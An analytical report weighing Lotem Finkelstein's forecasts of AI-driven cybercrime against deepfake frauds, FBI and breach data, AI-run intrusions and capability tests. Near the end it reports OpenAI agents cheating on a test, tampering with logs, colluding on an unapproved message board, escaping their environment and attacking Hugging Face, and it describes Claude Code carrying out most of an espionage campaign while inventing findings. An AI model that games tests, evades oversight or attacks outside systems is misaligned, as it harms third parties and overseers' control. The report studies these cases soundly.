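# Lotem Finkelstein's predictions about AI-driven cyber threats and how they held up

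## What did Lotem Finkelstein predict, and which predictions are Finkelstein's own?

Lotem Finkelstein is a cybersecurity researcher who leads Check Point Research, the threat-research arm of the Israeli company Check Point Software Technologies. The company sells security products to organizations, and its researchers publish reports on attacks and the people behind them. Finkelstein was an officer in Israeli military intelligence from 2005 to 2012 and joined Check Point in March 2015, according to The Org's career profile, *Lotem Finkelstein*. He worked there as a malware analyst and team leader before taking over the threat intelligence department in 2018, according to InfoconDB's conference biography, *Lotem Finkelstein*. He was Director of Check Point Research by April 2025 and a vice president by January 2026.

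Since 2025 Finkelstein has spoken for the group's reports on how criminals use AI. A few terms help in following them. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access, money or information. Phishing is social engineering by message, in which the attacker poses as a sender the victim trusts. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text and can write computer code and prose, including phishing messages. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to imitate a real person.

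An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands on a computer. An attack is autonomous when AI chooses and carries out most steps of the intrusion, with little human direction between them. The "expertise barrier" is the skill an attacker needs to carry out an attack. Some sellers claim to lower it with dark LLMs, language models that they market to criminals as free of safety limits. WormGPT is a well-known example.

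### The claims and their wording

Finkelstein's public record on AI attacks consists of quotations in three press releases and the introductions he signed for two annual reports.

Check Point issued the first press release on April 30, 2025, when it launched its first AI Security Report at the RSA Conference in San Francisco. Security Solutions Media's *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report* (2025) has the full text, and a copy that KBI.Media (2025) posted under the same title gives the date. Finkelstein also signed the introduction to the report itself, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025). His next quotation appeared on January 28, 2026, in Check Point's *2026 Cyber Security Report Shows Global Attacks Reach Record Levels* (2026). The latest appeared on July 13, 2026, in Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), which announced the second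 annual AI report, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Finkelstein signed the introduction to that report too.

| Date | Finkelstein's claim | Where | Kind of claim | Date or measurable outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2025 | Criminals' adoption of AI is "already reshaping the threat landscape" | Press release, Security Solutions Media | Description | Neither |
| April 30, 2025 | "Digital twins" are "just around the corner" | Press release, Security Solutions Media | Forecast | Neither |
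| April 2025 | AI threats are "no longer theoretical" | Signed introduction, Check Point Research | Description | Neither |
| January 28, 2026 | "early signs of autonomous techniques emerging" | Press release, Check Point | Mixture | Neither |
| July 13, 2026 | AI "is now running operations" that once took a skilled team | Press release, Check Point | Description | No number, but documented cases can confirm it |
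| July 13, 2026 | The expertise barrier "is disappearing" | Press release, Check Point | Mixture | Neither |
| July 2026 | The expertise barrier "has been compressing steadily" | Signed introduction, Check Point Research | Description | Neither |

Only one row is a plain forecast. Finkelstein described "digital twins" as "AI-driven replicas capable of mimicking human thought and behaviour", and said they would be more than lookalikes or soundalikes. Engineers use the term differently, for a software model of a machine.

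That distinction matters for scoring the forecast because much of the weaker version already existed. In the 2025 report, Check Point Research sorted deepfakes by how far the attacker had automated them. The lowest level is material prepared in advance, such as a recorded voice message. The next is live manipulation, where a person talks and software changes their face or voice. At the highest level, AI holds the whole conversation and responds to the victim. The researchers wrote that fully autonomous audio tools for large-scale phone scams were already available. In its online summary, Check Point Research described real-time, unscripted interaction by text and audio as possible, with video still advancing.

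Criminals could already buy a robot caller with a cloned voice in April 2025, so such a caller is no evidence that Finkelstein saw something coming. For the new part of the forecast to come true, software would have to imitate how a particular person thinks and behaves, and criminals would presumably have to be using it. Finkelstein's wording doesn't settle how convincing the imitation must be. A strict reader would want a case where the replica fooled someone who knew the person well, while a lenient one might accept any interactive impersonation that stays in character.

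The prediction also has no date. Finkelstein said it was "just around the corner", called the shift "imminent" and said it was not a distant future. Most people hearing that in April 2025 would probably have expected digital twins within a year or two. By the start of December 2026, nineteen months had passed, which is long enough to question the forecast but perhaps not to call it wrong.

The January 2026 statement is harder to get wrong. Finkelstein said attackers were moving from manual work to "increasingly higher levels of automation", then added the remark about early signs. The table counts the statement as a mixture because "early" and "emerging" suggest that more will follow. But the remark about early signs would still have been true if autonomous attacks had died out by the summer, so it deserves little credit as a prediction.

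By July 2026 Finkelstein had mostly stopped forecasting. The press quotation is about "what we documented this year", and the signed introduction calls the report "a record of what already happened" that sets the stage for what comes next. These claims describe past events, so they can be checked for accuracy but aren't predictions.

The two July versions of the claim about skill also differ. In the press release, the barrier "is disappearing", which implies that it will eventually be gone. In the signed introduction, it "has been compressing steadily". This is milder and easier to defend, because a barrier can compress for years and still keep most people out. Both versions carry Finkelstein's name, so both are fair to test, but neither includes a measure of skill, such as how much training an attacker needs now compared with two years ago.

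In July, Finkelstein said that "a year ago" his group had described AI as a force multiplier, which makes existing attacks faster and cheaper. But the group was still using that phrase as a heading less than six months earlier, in the online summary of Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026). Between late January and mid-July, the company's public account moved from "early signs" of autonomy to AI running whole operations, so if the July account is right, the company was cautious in January.

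### Finkelstein's words and Check Point's

The evidence supports crediting Finkelstein with only some of Check Point's AI forecasts, even though he runs the research group and the company's spokespeople tend to say similar things. Statements quoted under his name are his. The two AI Security Reports are his in a weaker sense, because he introduced and signed them and so vouches for the findings, but nothing shows that he wrote the chapters. Forecasts from the company at large or from his colleagues are not his.

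Counting only Finkelstein's own predictions changes the picture, because other people at Check Point have forecast much more freely. The clearest example is the company's list of predictions for 2025, which Dorit Dor, then the chief technology officer, presented. Dequito (2024) reported it on November 4, 2024, in *Check Point predicts AI will shape cyber threats by 2025*. According to the more detailed version in Security Solutions Media's *The Rise of AI-Driven Attacks, Quantum Threats, and Social Media Exploitation*, the company predicted that attackers would use AI for highly personalized phishing and for malware that learns from real-time data to avoid detection. It also predicted that deepfakes would become more convincing and threaten financial transactions, and that smaller groups would run large operations "without needing advanced expertise".

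That last item makes the same point about the expertise barrier that Finkelstein made in July 2026, but it came twenty months earlier and specified a year. The idea was already old at Check Point. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) warned that ChatGPT's ability to generate code could help less-skilled attackers; the warning is not credited to Finkelstein. Oded Vanunu, who headed the company's research on product vulnerabilities, said much the same after trying the GPT-4 version for a day, telling SecurityBrief UK that it could empower "even non-technical" bad actors. Any credit for predicting early that attackers would need less skill should go to these people.

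Check Point's forecast of autonomous attacks also predates Finkelstein's "early signs" of January 2026. In October 2025, *AI 2030* (2025) predicted an era of "autonomous, self-optimizing AI threat actors" that would plan, execute and refine attacks with little or no human oversight. That claim is much bolder than anything Finkelstein said in January, and the title at least suggests a time frame.

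Ofir Israel, Check Point's vice president for threat prevention and AI products, made the prediction closest to Finkelstein's on impersonation. Angelo reported in *Check Point warns* that Israel chose the "Adaptive Deepfake Social Engineering Agent" as the most dangerous threat of 2026. Such an agent would hold a full conversation, adjust its tone in real time and deliver malware along with the deepfake. This sounds close to a digital twin, but the prediction is easier to check because Israel named a year and listed things the agent would do, none of which requires it to think like the person it imitates. A scam could therefore match Israel's description without fulfilling Finkelstein's forecast.

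Jonathan Zanger, a later chief technology officer, said in 2026 that exploiting software flaws "has gone autonomous", adding that this was not a future risk. Like Finkelstein's July statement, Zanger's remark describes what was already happening and is not a prediction. IT-Online reported it along with Check Point's figure for the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers, which fell from roughly a year in 2021 to under a day in early 2026.

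Counting only the predictions attributed to Finkelstein by name probably understates his influence. A head of research presumably has some say in what the company predicts, and the group's unsigned work may contain his ideas. But there's no way to tell how much he contributed, and guessing would mean judging him on other people's predictions.

No AI forecast in Finkelstein's own name from 2020 to 2024 has turned up, either under that spelling or under "Finkelsteen", which older coverage sometimes uses. Check Point published predictions in those years, but as a company. For 2021, Check Point (2020) led with attacks exploiting COVID-19, new malware, cyber-conflict and threats to 5G networks. Its list for 2022, which survives as the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime predictions for 2022* (2021), included deepfakes, cryptocurrency and mobile wallets. Sergey Shykevich, of the company's threat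 intelligence team, discussed AI and malware in an interview with Check Point that looked ahead to 2024. Security Informed's *Lotem Finkelsteen* lists news items about flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers and a six-year surveillance operation apparently run from Iran, neither of which concerns AI.

No forecast by Finkelstein has turned up after July 13, 2026, either. His colleagues did much of the public speaking that year. Shykevich, Israel and Shahar Tal presented the second AI report in the webinar for Check Point's *From Assistant to Operator*, and Zanger gave the interview behind The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered cyberattacks outpace security patches, expert warns*. But Finkelstein co-hosted the opening keynote that accompanied Check Point's *Cyber Security Report 2026*, so he may have made spoken forecasts that never appeared in print.

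### How to judge a claim like these

A forecast has to come before the event, and many rows of the table fail that test. When Finkelstein said in July 2026 that AI was running operations, he was reporting intrusions that had already happened. He may well have been right, and that would be to his group's credit as researchers, but the statement is weak evidence of his foresight.

A forecast is specific if two people who disagreed about it could later agree on who was right. Dor's predictions meet this test in part, because they name a year. "Just around the corner" and "disappearing" don't meet it. Vague claims can still turn out true, but a sympathetic reader can nearly always find an incident that fits them, so a match counts for less. It counts for even less when the claim extends a trend that everyone in the field could see. For example, by 2025 it was a safe bet that phishing would improve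 once criminals had software that writes fluent prose.

Finally, we should check whether evidence from outside Check Point supports the claim, because the company has a commercial interest in it. Its July 2026 press release follows Finkelstein's warning with advice for defenders that promotes Check Point products, including ThreatCloud AI for stopping attacks at machine speed and Workforce AI Security for controlling what employees type into chatbots. Alarming findings help sell these products. The findings may still be true, and with so many customers, Check Point sees attacks that academics never will.

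The need is greatest where a claim rests on telemetry, the data a security company collects from the products its customers run. For example, Check Point reported that one in 54 of employees' AI prompts put sensitive data at high risk in September 2025. Its January 2026 figure, for a three-month period, was one in 41, and by July it was one in 25. The rise may be real, but outsiders can't rerun the count, and a change in the mix of customers or in what the company treats as high risk could also move the number.

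AI companies that watch for abuse of their own models, government agencies and rival security firms can corroborate Check Point's accounts, but only if their evidence is independent. The July press release describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies "according to industry reports", so Check Point's account and the original investigation count as one piece of evidence. The outside record is also incomplete, as Finkelstein himself pointed out. He wrote that in most of the cases behind the 2026 report, the AI's role came to light through the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, and nothing the victim had in place caught it. Careful attackers who run their own models will therefore mostly be missing from the record, so a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that a forecast has failed.

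## Did AI impersonation and phishing grow as Finkelstein forecast?

Finkelstein forecast in April 2025 that digital twins were close, so a fair test has to start from what criminals could already do that month. The 2025 report's three levels of deepfake automation are the columns of a grid whose rows are text, audio and video.

| | Made in advance | In real time | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
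| Text | Prepared emails and scripts | Replies generated during an exchange | AI holds the whole conversation |
| Audio | Recorded impersonations | A person talks through an altered voice | AI holds the whole phone call |
| Video | Prepared deepfake videos | A person appears with a swapped face | AI holds the whole video call |

A red mark on the original grid meant that criminals were both selling a technique and using it in real attacks. In its 2026 report, Check Point Research wrote that it had since found every combination except fully autonomous interactive video. But the report described a looser standard, which counted a technique if it had appeared in an incident or if someone was selling it.

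The difference matters most for the fully autonomous column, where much of the 2025 evidence came from advertisements. An advertisement shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, which is weaker evidence of attacks than a known victim. The text example was X137, a tool advertised on dark-web forums that uses Google's Gemini model to chat with many Telegram users at once.

### What criminals could already do

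The best-known video case is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, criminals impersonated senior executives on a live video call and convinced an employee to transfer money, which cost the firm £20 million. Check Point Research classified the case as real-time manipulation, but a live call doesn't prove that software was altering faces as people spoke, because criminals can also play prepared clips into a call.

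The Italian voice fraud is closer to what Finkelstein had in mind. Scammers reportedly used live voice-cloning software to pose as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked Crosetto's wealthy contacts for money to free hostages. They targeted several prominent people, including the designer Giorgio Armani, and at least one person who knew Crosetto was fooled and sent a significant sum. This happened before Finkelstein made the forecast. But a human presumably did the talking and decided what to say.

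The simpler automated phone systems on sale at the time followed a script to get one-time passwords, the short codes that confirm a login. More advanced ones adapted to the victim's answers. One seller told Check Point Research that the AI could handle "any topic, any field, any language, any voice", but the seller had reason to exaggerate, and the sample calls were only in Russian and Spanish. A system like this cost about $20,000 with training and support, or roughly $500 plus $1.50 a minute.

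### Voice, face, conversation and reasoning

The digital-twin forecast involves four abilities that can be tested separately, and they have developed at very different speeds.

Voice impersonation had advanced the most. By July 2026, Check Point Research believed anyone could clone a voice from a short sample. Its main new example was ATHR, a criminal platform whose AI voice agents take people through a fake account-recovery call to get their one-time passcode. One operator can run several of these calls at once, targeting customers of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Coinbase. Check Point's researchers took the case from the security company Abnormal AI, so the evidence is at least not their own.

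ATHR seems very similar to the phone systems already on sale in early 2025. It also doesn't need to imitate a specific person, because its agents presumably pose as support staff, and customers don't know how a given support worker normally talks or thinks. A service like this can steal many passwords without any progress toward digital twins.

Face impersonation mostly changed by becoming more widespread. UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea, reportedly used deepfake video calls and hijacked Telegram accounts to trick people in the cryptocurrency business into giving up their credentials. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia hired people, whom they called "AI models", to run face-swapping software during romance and investment scams. These workers are humans who use AI-generated faces, and they do the part of the work that a digital twin would take over.

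AI does hold whole conversations in text. Researchers tracked more than 23,000 web domains that led victims into chat groups, where chatbots posed as financial advisers and kept an investment scam going with little human involvement. Check Point Research investigated a similar fraud, OPCOPRO, whose victims joined WhatsApp or Telegram groups of about 90 members, nearly all of them fake, and watched AI-generated "investors" celebrate invented profits. The accompanying apps had no trading function, and a remote server generated a fake figure for every balance.

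In a blog post on the 2025 report, Check Point Research loosely forecast AI that could hold a video conversation without a human, describing video as "only advancements away". More than a year later, the group still described fully autonomous interactive video as not yet seen. That doesn't prove nobody has used it, because a victim may have no way to tell whether a person was behind the face.

The nearest thing to imitating a particular person's reasoning is EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals pay to use. As Check Point Research described it, the attack runs in steps:

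1. A fake login page captures the victim's access credentials.
2. Llama models, which are Meta's freely available language models, search the victim's mailbox for financial details.
3. The models write a scam email in the victim's own style, and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, handles translation.
4. A companion module can plant fake calendar invitations, so that the fraudulent request looks expected.

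Imitating a specific person is a real advance on generic phishing, but style is the easiest part to imitate. A language model can copy someone's greetings, favourite phrases and sentence length from old emails without being able to predict how that person would respond to an awkward question. EvilTokens mostly avoids this problem because a single plausible email about an invoice may be enough. The stolen mailbox also supplies facts that an outsider wouldn't know, and these probably do as much to win trust as the style does.

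Criminals haven't gone further, perhaps because inventing a person is easier than copying a real one. Much of the 2026 chapter is about invented people. It describes fake investors, fake job applicants, and more than 10,000 fake identity documents from a service called OnlyFake. An invented person can't be caught acting out of character, so the criminal can skip the hardest part of building a twin.

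### The 41% figure

Check Point Research warned in 2026 that faces no longer prove identity, writing that even people trained to spot fake faces caught only about 41% of AI-generated ones, against about 30% for ordinary viewers. The figures match those in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), but Check Point misdescribed the 41% group, who had received no training.

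An online experiment tested 63 super-recognizers, people who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces, and two groups of ordinary participants (61 and 62 people). They saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to judge whether it was real. The researchers used 80 real photographs and 80 images from StyleGAN3, a face-generating program. The super-recognizers caught 41% of the fakes, and the ordinary groups caught 31% and 30%.

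Separate groups took the same test after about five minutes of training, in which the researchers pointed out flaws such as badly drawn hair and gave feedback on practice faces. The 76 trained super-recognizers caught 64% of the fakes, which is the figure that fits Check Point Research's description. The 70 trained ordinary participants caught 51%. The researchers had not yet tested whether the benefit lasts, according to the University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* (2025).

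The 41% leaves out how people judged the real photographs, so it isn't a measure of overall accuracy. The untrained participants tended to answer "real" whatever they saw. When Gray and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the untrained super-recognizers did about as well as guessing, and the untrained ordinary participants did worse.

Check Point Research linked its figure to a different paper, in the British Journal of Psychology. It's probably the study Gilbert (2026) describes in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*. In that study, 36 super-recognizers and 89 other people judged faces after the researchers had removed any with obvious flaws. People of average ability did slightly better than chance, and the super-recognizers did only a little better than they did.

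Both studies support the broader warning that most people can't reliably spot a good AI-generated face, but they tested still pictures of strangers. A digital twin would have to pass as someone the victim knows while moving and talking. That could be much harder, though perhaps not if the victim is busy and the video is blurry.

### How much of the fraud involves AI?

In April 2025, Finkelstein also claimed that criminals' use of AI was already reshaping the threat landscape, which is a claim about scale. Check Point Research wrote in 2026 that several kinds of AI impersonation had gone from "available" to "prevalent" within a year. It supported this with cases, which can show that AI impersonation happens but not how often.

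The best outside count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints, about 2%, as related to AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts the reported losses from those complaints at $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion total.

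Investment scams made up $632 million of those AI-linked losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, is a better test of Finkelstein's forecast because it often involves imitating a particular person. AI-linked losses from this type of fraud came to only $30.3 million, about 1% of the $3 billion in total losses that IC3 reports for it.

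These shares are probably too low. A complaint gets the label when it mentions AI, and someone who falls for a well-written email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI has warned the AI figures may be understated. Some victims may also blame AI wrongly, but I expect this error is smaller.

The FBI figures can't show whether AI-related complaints grew either, because 2025 was the first year the FBI counted them separately. Total complaints did grow. IC3 received 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and about 149,000 more in 2025. Even if every AI-related complaint happened only because of AI, those complaints would explain only about 15% of the rise. AI could be the main cause only if the FBI's count missed most AI-related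 cases.

Breach data from companies doesn't show a surge in phishing. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of them, the same share as the year before. Pretexting, where an attacker builds trust with a made-up story, often by phone, reached 6%. Phishing may still have grown overall if other kinds of attack grew just as fast. The data also run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they include six months before Finkelstein's forecast and nothing from 2026.

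Verizon found that phone and text lures worked better than email in simulated attacks, which organizations use to test their own staff. The median click rate was 40% higher for those channels. The sample was small, with only 35 campaigns outside email. Verizon also reported no separate result for AI, and people can send phone and text lures without it. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to send AI-written and human-written lures to similar groups of people through the same channel and compare the clicks.

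IBM's data also don't distinguish cloned voices from ordinary callers. Its study of 602 breached organizations found voice or text-message phishing in 17% of attacks and tricks such as posing as help-desk staff in 13%, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

In January 2026, Check Point reported a much more dramatic figure, an average of 1,968 attacks a week per organization in 2025, 70% more than in 2023. That implies a 2023 average of around 1,160. Generative AI spread over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the increase.

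But the count comes from customer telemetry, with the weaknesses already described, and it doesn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. The weekly average may also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. In its summary of the same annual report, Check Point Research described ransomware gangs splitting into smaller groups, more attacks on poorly monitored devices such as routers, and hacking tied to wars and political conflicts. The 70% figure could help test Finkelstein's claim only if the company labeled attacks by whether AI was involved, using the same method each year.

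### Verdict on each part

| Part of the claim | By April 2025 | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Cloned voices in real frauds | Easier cloning, ready-made calling services | True, but already true when forecast |
| Face | Live face-swapping with a human behind it | Wider use by scam compounds and a state-linked group | True, but already true when forecast |
| Live conversation | Autonomous text and audio tools on sale | Chatbots and voice agents in working scams, no known autonomous video | Partly fulfilled |
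| A particular person's reasoning | No known case | Copied writing style only | Not fulfilled |
| AI reshaping fraud overall | Individual cases, no count | About 2% of FBI complaints and 4% of losses | Real harm, growth unproven |

The phone systems of January 2025 already qualified as digital twins if the term covers any interactive impersonation. A stricter definition requires the replica to reason like a particular person, and there was no public case of that by the start of December 2026. By that definition, the forecast that digital twins were "just around the corner" overestimated either the technology or the effort criminals would need to make.

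## Did AI begin to run cyberattacks by itself?

AI did begin to run large parts of real intrusions, but Finkelstein didn't predict it. Finkelstein first spoke of autonomous attacks in January 2026, two months after the best-known early case became public. By July, Finkelstein was describing them as established fact.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes that early case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the name GTG-1002 to the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the campaign. In a later case, an attacker used AI to breach nine Mexican government agencies. In another later case, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

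| Date | Event | Finkelstein's position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | AI threats are "no longer theoretical", with no mention of AI-run intrusions |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects GTG-1002 | |
| November 2025 | Anthropic tells the public | |
| Late December 2025 | The Mexican breach begins | |
| January 28, 2026 | The Mexican breach is under way but not yet public | "early signs of autonomous techniques emerging" |
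| February 24, 2026 | The Mexican breach becomes public | |
| July 7–13, 2026 | OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | |
| July 13, 2026 | | AI "is now running operations" |
| December 1, 2026 | A UK government body publishes its test of two OpenAI models | |

### Autonomy in the 2025 report

According to the Check Point Research report that Finkelstein introduced in April 2025, criminals' AI worked on its own only in social engineering, for example as chatbots and robot callers. In the rest of an attack, AI assisted criminals, who used it to improve malicious code and search through stolen passwords. The leader of FunkSec, a ransomware group, said AI powered at least 20% of the group's operations. State-backed hackers used Google's Gemini as an assistant at every stage of an attack.

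The report's chapter on helping security researchers does contain a good sketch of what was coming. A researcher asks a language model to download a router's software and list the programs exposed to the network. The researcher picks one as a target. The model then works out how that program communicates, builds a tool to bombard it with malformed data, and keeps improving the tool. By the end, the researcher only has to monitor progress and can start on something else.

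Attackers could divide the work in the same way, and less than five months later Anthropic caught a group doing so, but Check Point Research never wrote that they would. Its only warning about AI agents was that attackers might manipulate a company's own agents.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic found that the group had built a system around Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, and aimed it at about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. "A handful" of the intrusions succeeded. The work went roughly like this:

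1. The human operators chose the targets.
2. Claude mapped the targets' networks, working on several at once.
3. Claude looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A human reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
4. Once inside, Claude collected logins and tried them on other systems. Humans approved access to the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. A human decided what to steal.
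6. Claude kept notes on everything, so that another operator could take over.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The system made several requests a second at its busiest, which no one could do by hand.

The 80 to 90% figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and never defined a unit of tactical work. It could also see only what happened on Claude. People must have put some effort into building the attack system, and the total would omit anything they did with other tools, so the human share may well have been higher.

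Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A more basic objection is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's account. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could search for in their own records. Check Point Research raised this objection in its 2026 report but used GTG-1002 as its first example of AI operating attacks.

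I have found no direct reply from Anthropic. The closest is its original account, where it wrote that it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organizations. Those recipients may have been able to confirm parts of the story, but they haven't done so publicly. I still find the account fairly credible, because Anthropic was admitting that spies had used its product successfully and that the product kept inventing results. But the story also makes Claude look capable, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders should adopt AI.

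### Was "early signs" a forecast?

Finkelstein's January statement is hard to read as a forecast, since GTG-1002 was already public. The sentence begins "We are seeing", and it accompanied an annual report that Check Point Research says "consolidates our research efforts throughout 2025".

Finkelstein's description was cautious. If Anthropic was right, an AI that does most of the hands-on work against 30 targets is more than an early sign. But a careful researcher might have used the same words about a single case that nobody outside Anthropic could verify. That caution would show good judgment of evidence, but it has little to do with foresight.

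Check Point's *AI 2030* forecast, which doesn't have Finkelstein's name on it, has a better claim to having predicted the campaign. It appeared in October 2025, after Anthropic had detected the campaign but before the public knew about it.

### The Mexican breach and the "sole operation"

By July 2026 there was a second major case, a breach of Mexican government and private citizen records. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, investigated the breach and recovered a detailed record from the attacker's servers. It published a blog post on February 24 and a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*.

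As Check Point Research summarized the findings, a single operator got into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and exposed roughly 400 million records, including tax, vehicle, patient and election records. The operator used Claude Code to break in and explore. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyzed the stolen data, and its output supplied instructions for further Claude sessions.

The operator typed 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, and the AI ran 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction.

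AI entered nearly all the commands, but a person kept giving it instructions. The 1,088 instructions over about seven weeks average roughly 20 a day, which suggests someone was working steadily. But one instruction might have set off fifty commands and the next only one, and "carry on" counts the same as choosing which agency to attack. To judge how autonomous the AI was, we'd want to know how many instructions changed the plan.

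In July, Finkelstein said that AI was running attacks "as a sole operation" where criminals had once needed a skilled team. The original wording is garbled and can be read two ways. If he meant that AI runs the operation alone, both the Mexican case and GTG-1002 contradict him. In the Mexican case, a human gave the AI a new instruction every five commands or so, and in GTG-1002, humans chose the targets and approved the key steps. If he meant that one person with AI can now do what used to take a team, the Mexican case is a very good example. He probably meant the second, since Check Point's own press release described "a single operator" running two AI tools, but many readers would have understood the first.

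Some of the facts are disputed. Live Science attributed the breach to a small group, which would weaken the example, but Gambit put "a single operator" in the title of its technical report. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Their denials mainly concern whether the attacker got in and took data. There is better evidence that someone used Claude for the attempt. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

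Check Point Research also wrote that AI-operated attacks had "spread from nation states to ordinary cyber criminals". The Mexican attacker was after money, so such attacks have at least reached criminals. The 2026 report mentions a few other cases, though too few to show how common such attacks are. In one, an AI agent took over after the initial break-in and copied out a database in less than an hour. In another, attackers used Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek against FortiGate firewalls in many countries. AI had a less direct role in Bissa Scanner, a large campaign to steal logins, where it helped the operator improve the tools and choose which victims to pursue.

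### What AI can do without human help

AI might be able to run an attack alone before anyone uses it that way, so tests of its abilities matter as well as criminals' behaviour. The clearest test appears in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute is a UK government body that tests AI models, and Zero Energy is its hardest simulated company network. The researchers gave this network stronger defences than their earlier ones and did not plant a way in. Security reviewers had also checked the design, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

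Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Several conditions made this easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public versions have.
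- Nobody was defending the network. A real security team might notice the intruder and lock it out.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended.

The lack of defenders seems to me the most important limitation. The models did not have to avoid detection, and an attack that works on an unmonitored network may fail within minutes on a monitored one. The safeguards matter less than one might expect, because the attackers in both earlier cases got a commercial model to do the work anyway.

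Even so, progress was fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Eight months later, two models were reliably beating a much harder network.

Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. The model also did worse on "Medium" challenges (30%) than on "Hard" ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for AI.

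OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability comes close to the strict reading of Finkelstein's claim. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. After Finkelstein's statement, OpenAI said early tests of Astra were strong enough that it couldn't rule this out. Those tests concern what a model could do in principle, and they don't show that any criminal had handed over a whole operation to AI.

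### The Hugging Face break-in

The case that best fits "AI by itself" had no criminal behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

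The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary under the same title that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each supposed to be isolated in its own environment, shared ideas on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

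The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of capability than a simulation, because it hit a real company with real defences. It was also more autonomous than GTG-1002 or the Mexican breach, since no human chose the target or approved the attack. But it is very weak evidence about crime, because the agents had an AI company's computing power and weren't stealing for anyone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to investigate only July 7 to 13.

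Finkelstein's statement came out on the last day of that period and was about what Check Point had documented over the previous year. The break-in makes the strict reading of the claim look less far-fetched, but Finkelstein shouldn't get credit for it.

### Did exploits go from days to hours?

Check Point also said in the July press release that the "vulnerability window" had "collapsed from days to hours", meaning that AI can turn a newly published flaw into a working exploit within hours. This claim isn't part of Finkelstein's quotation, though Finkelstein vouched for the report behind it.

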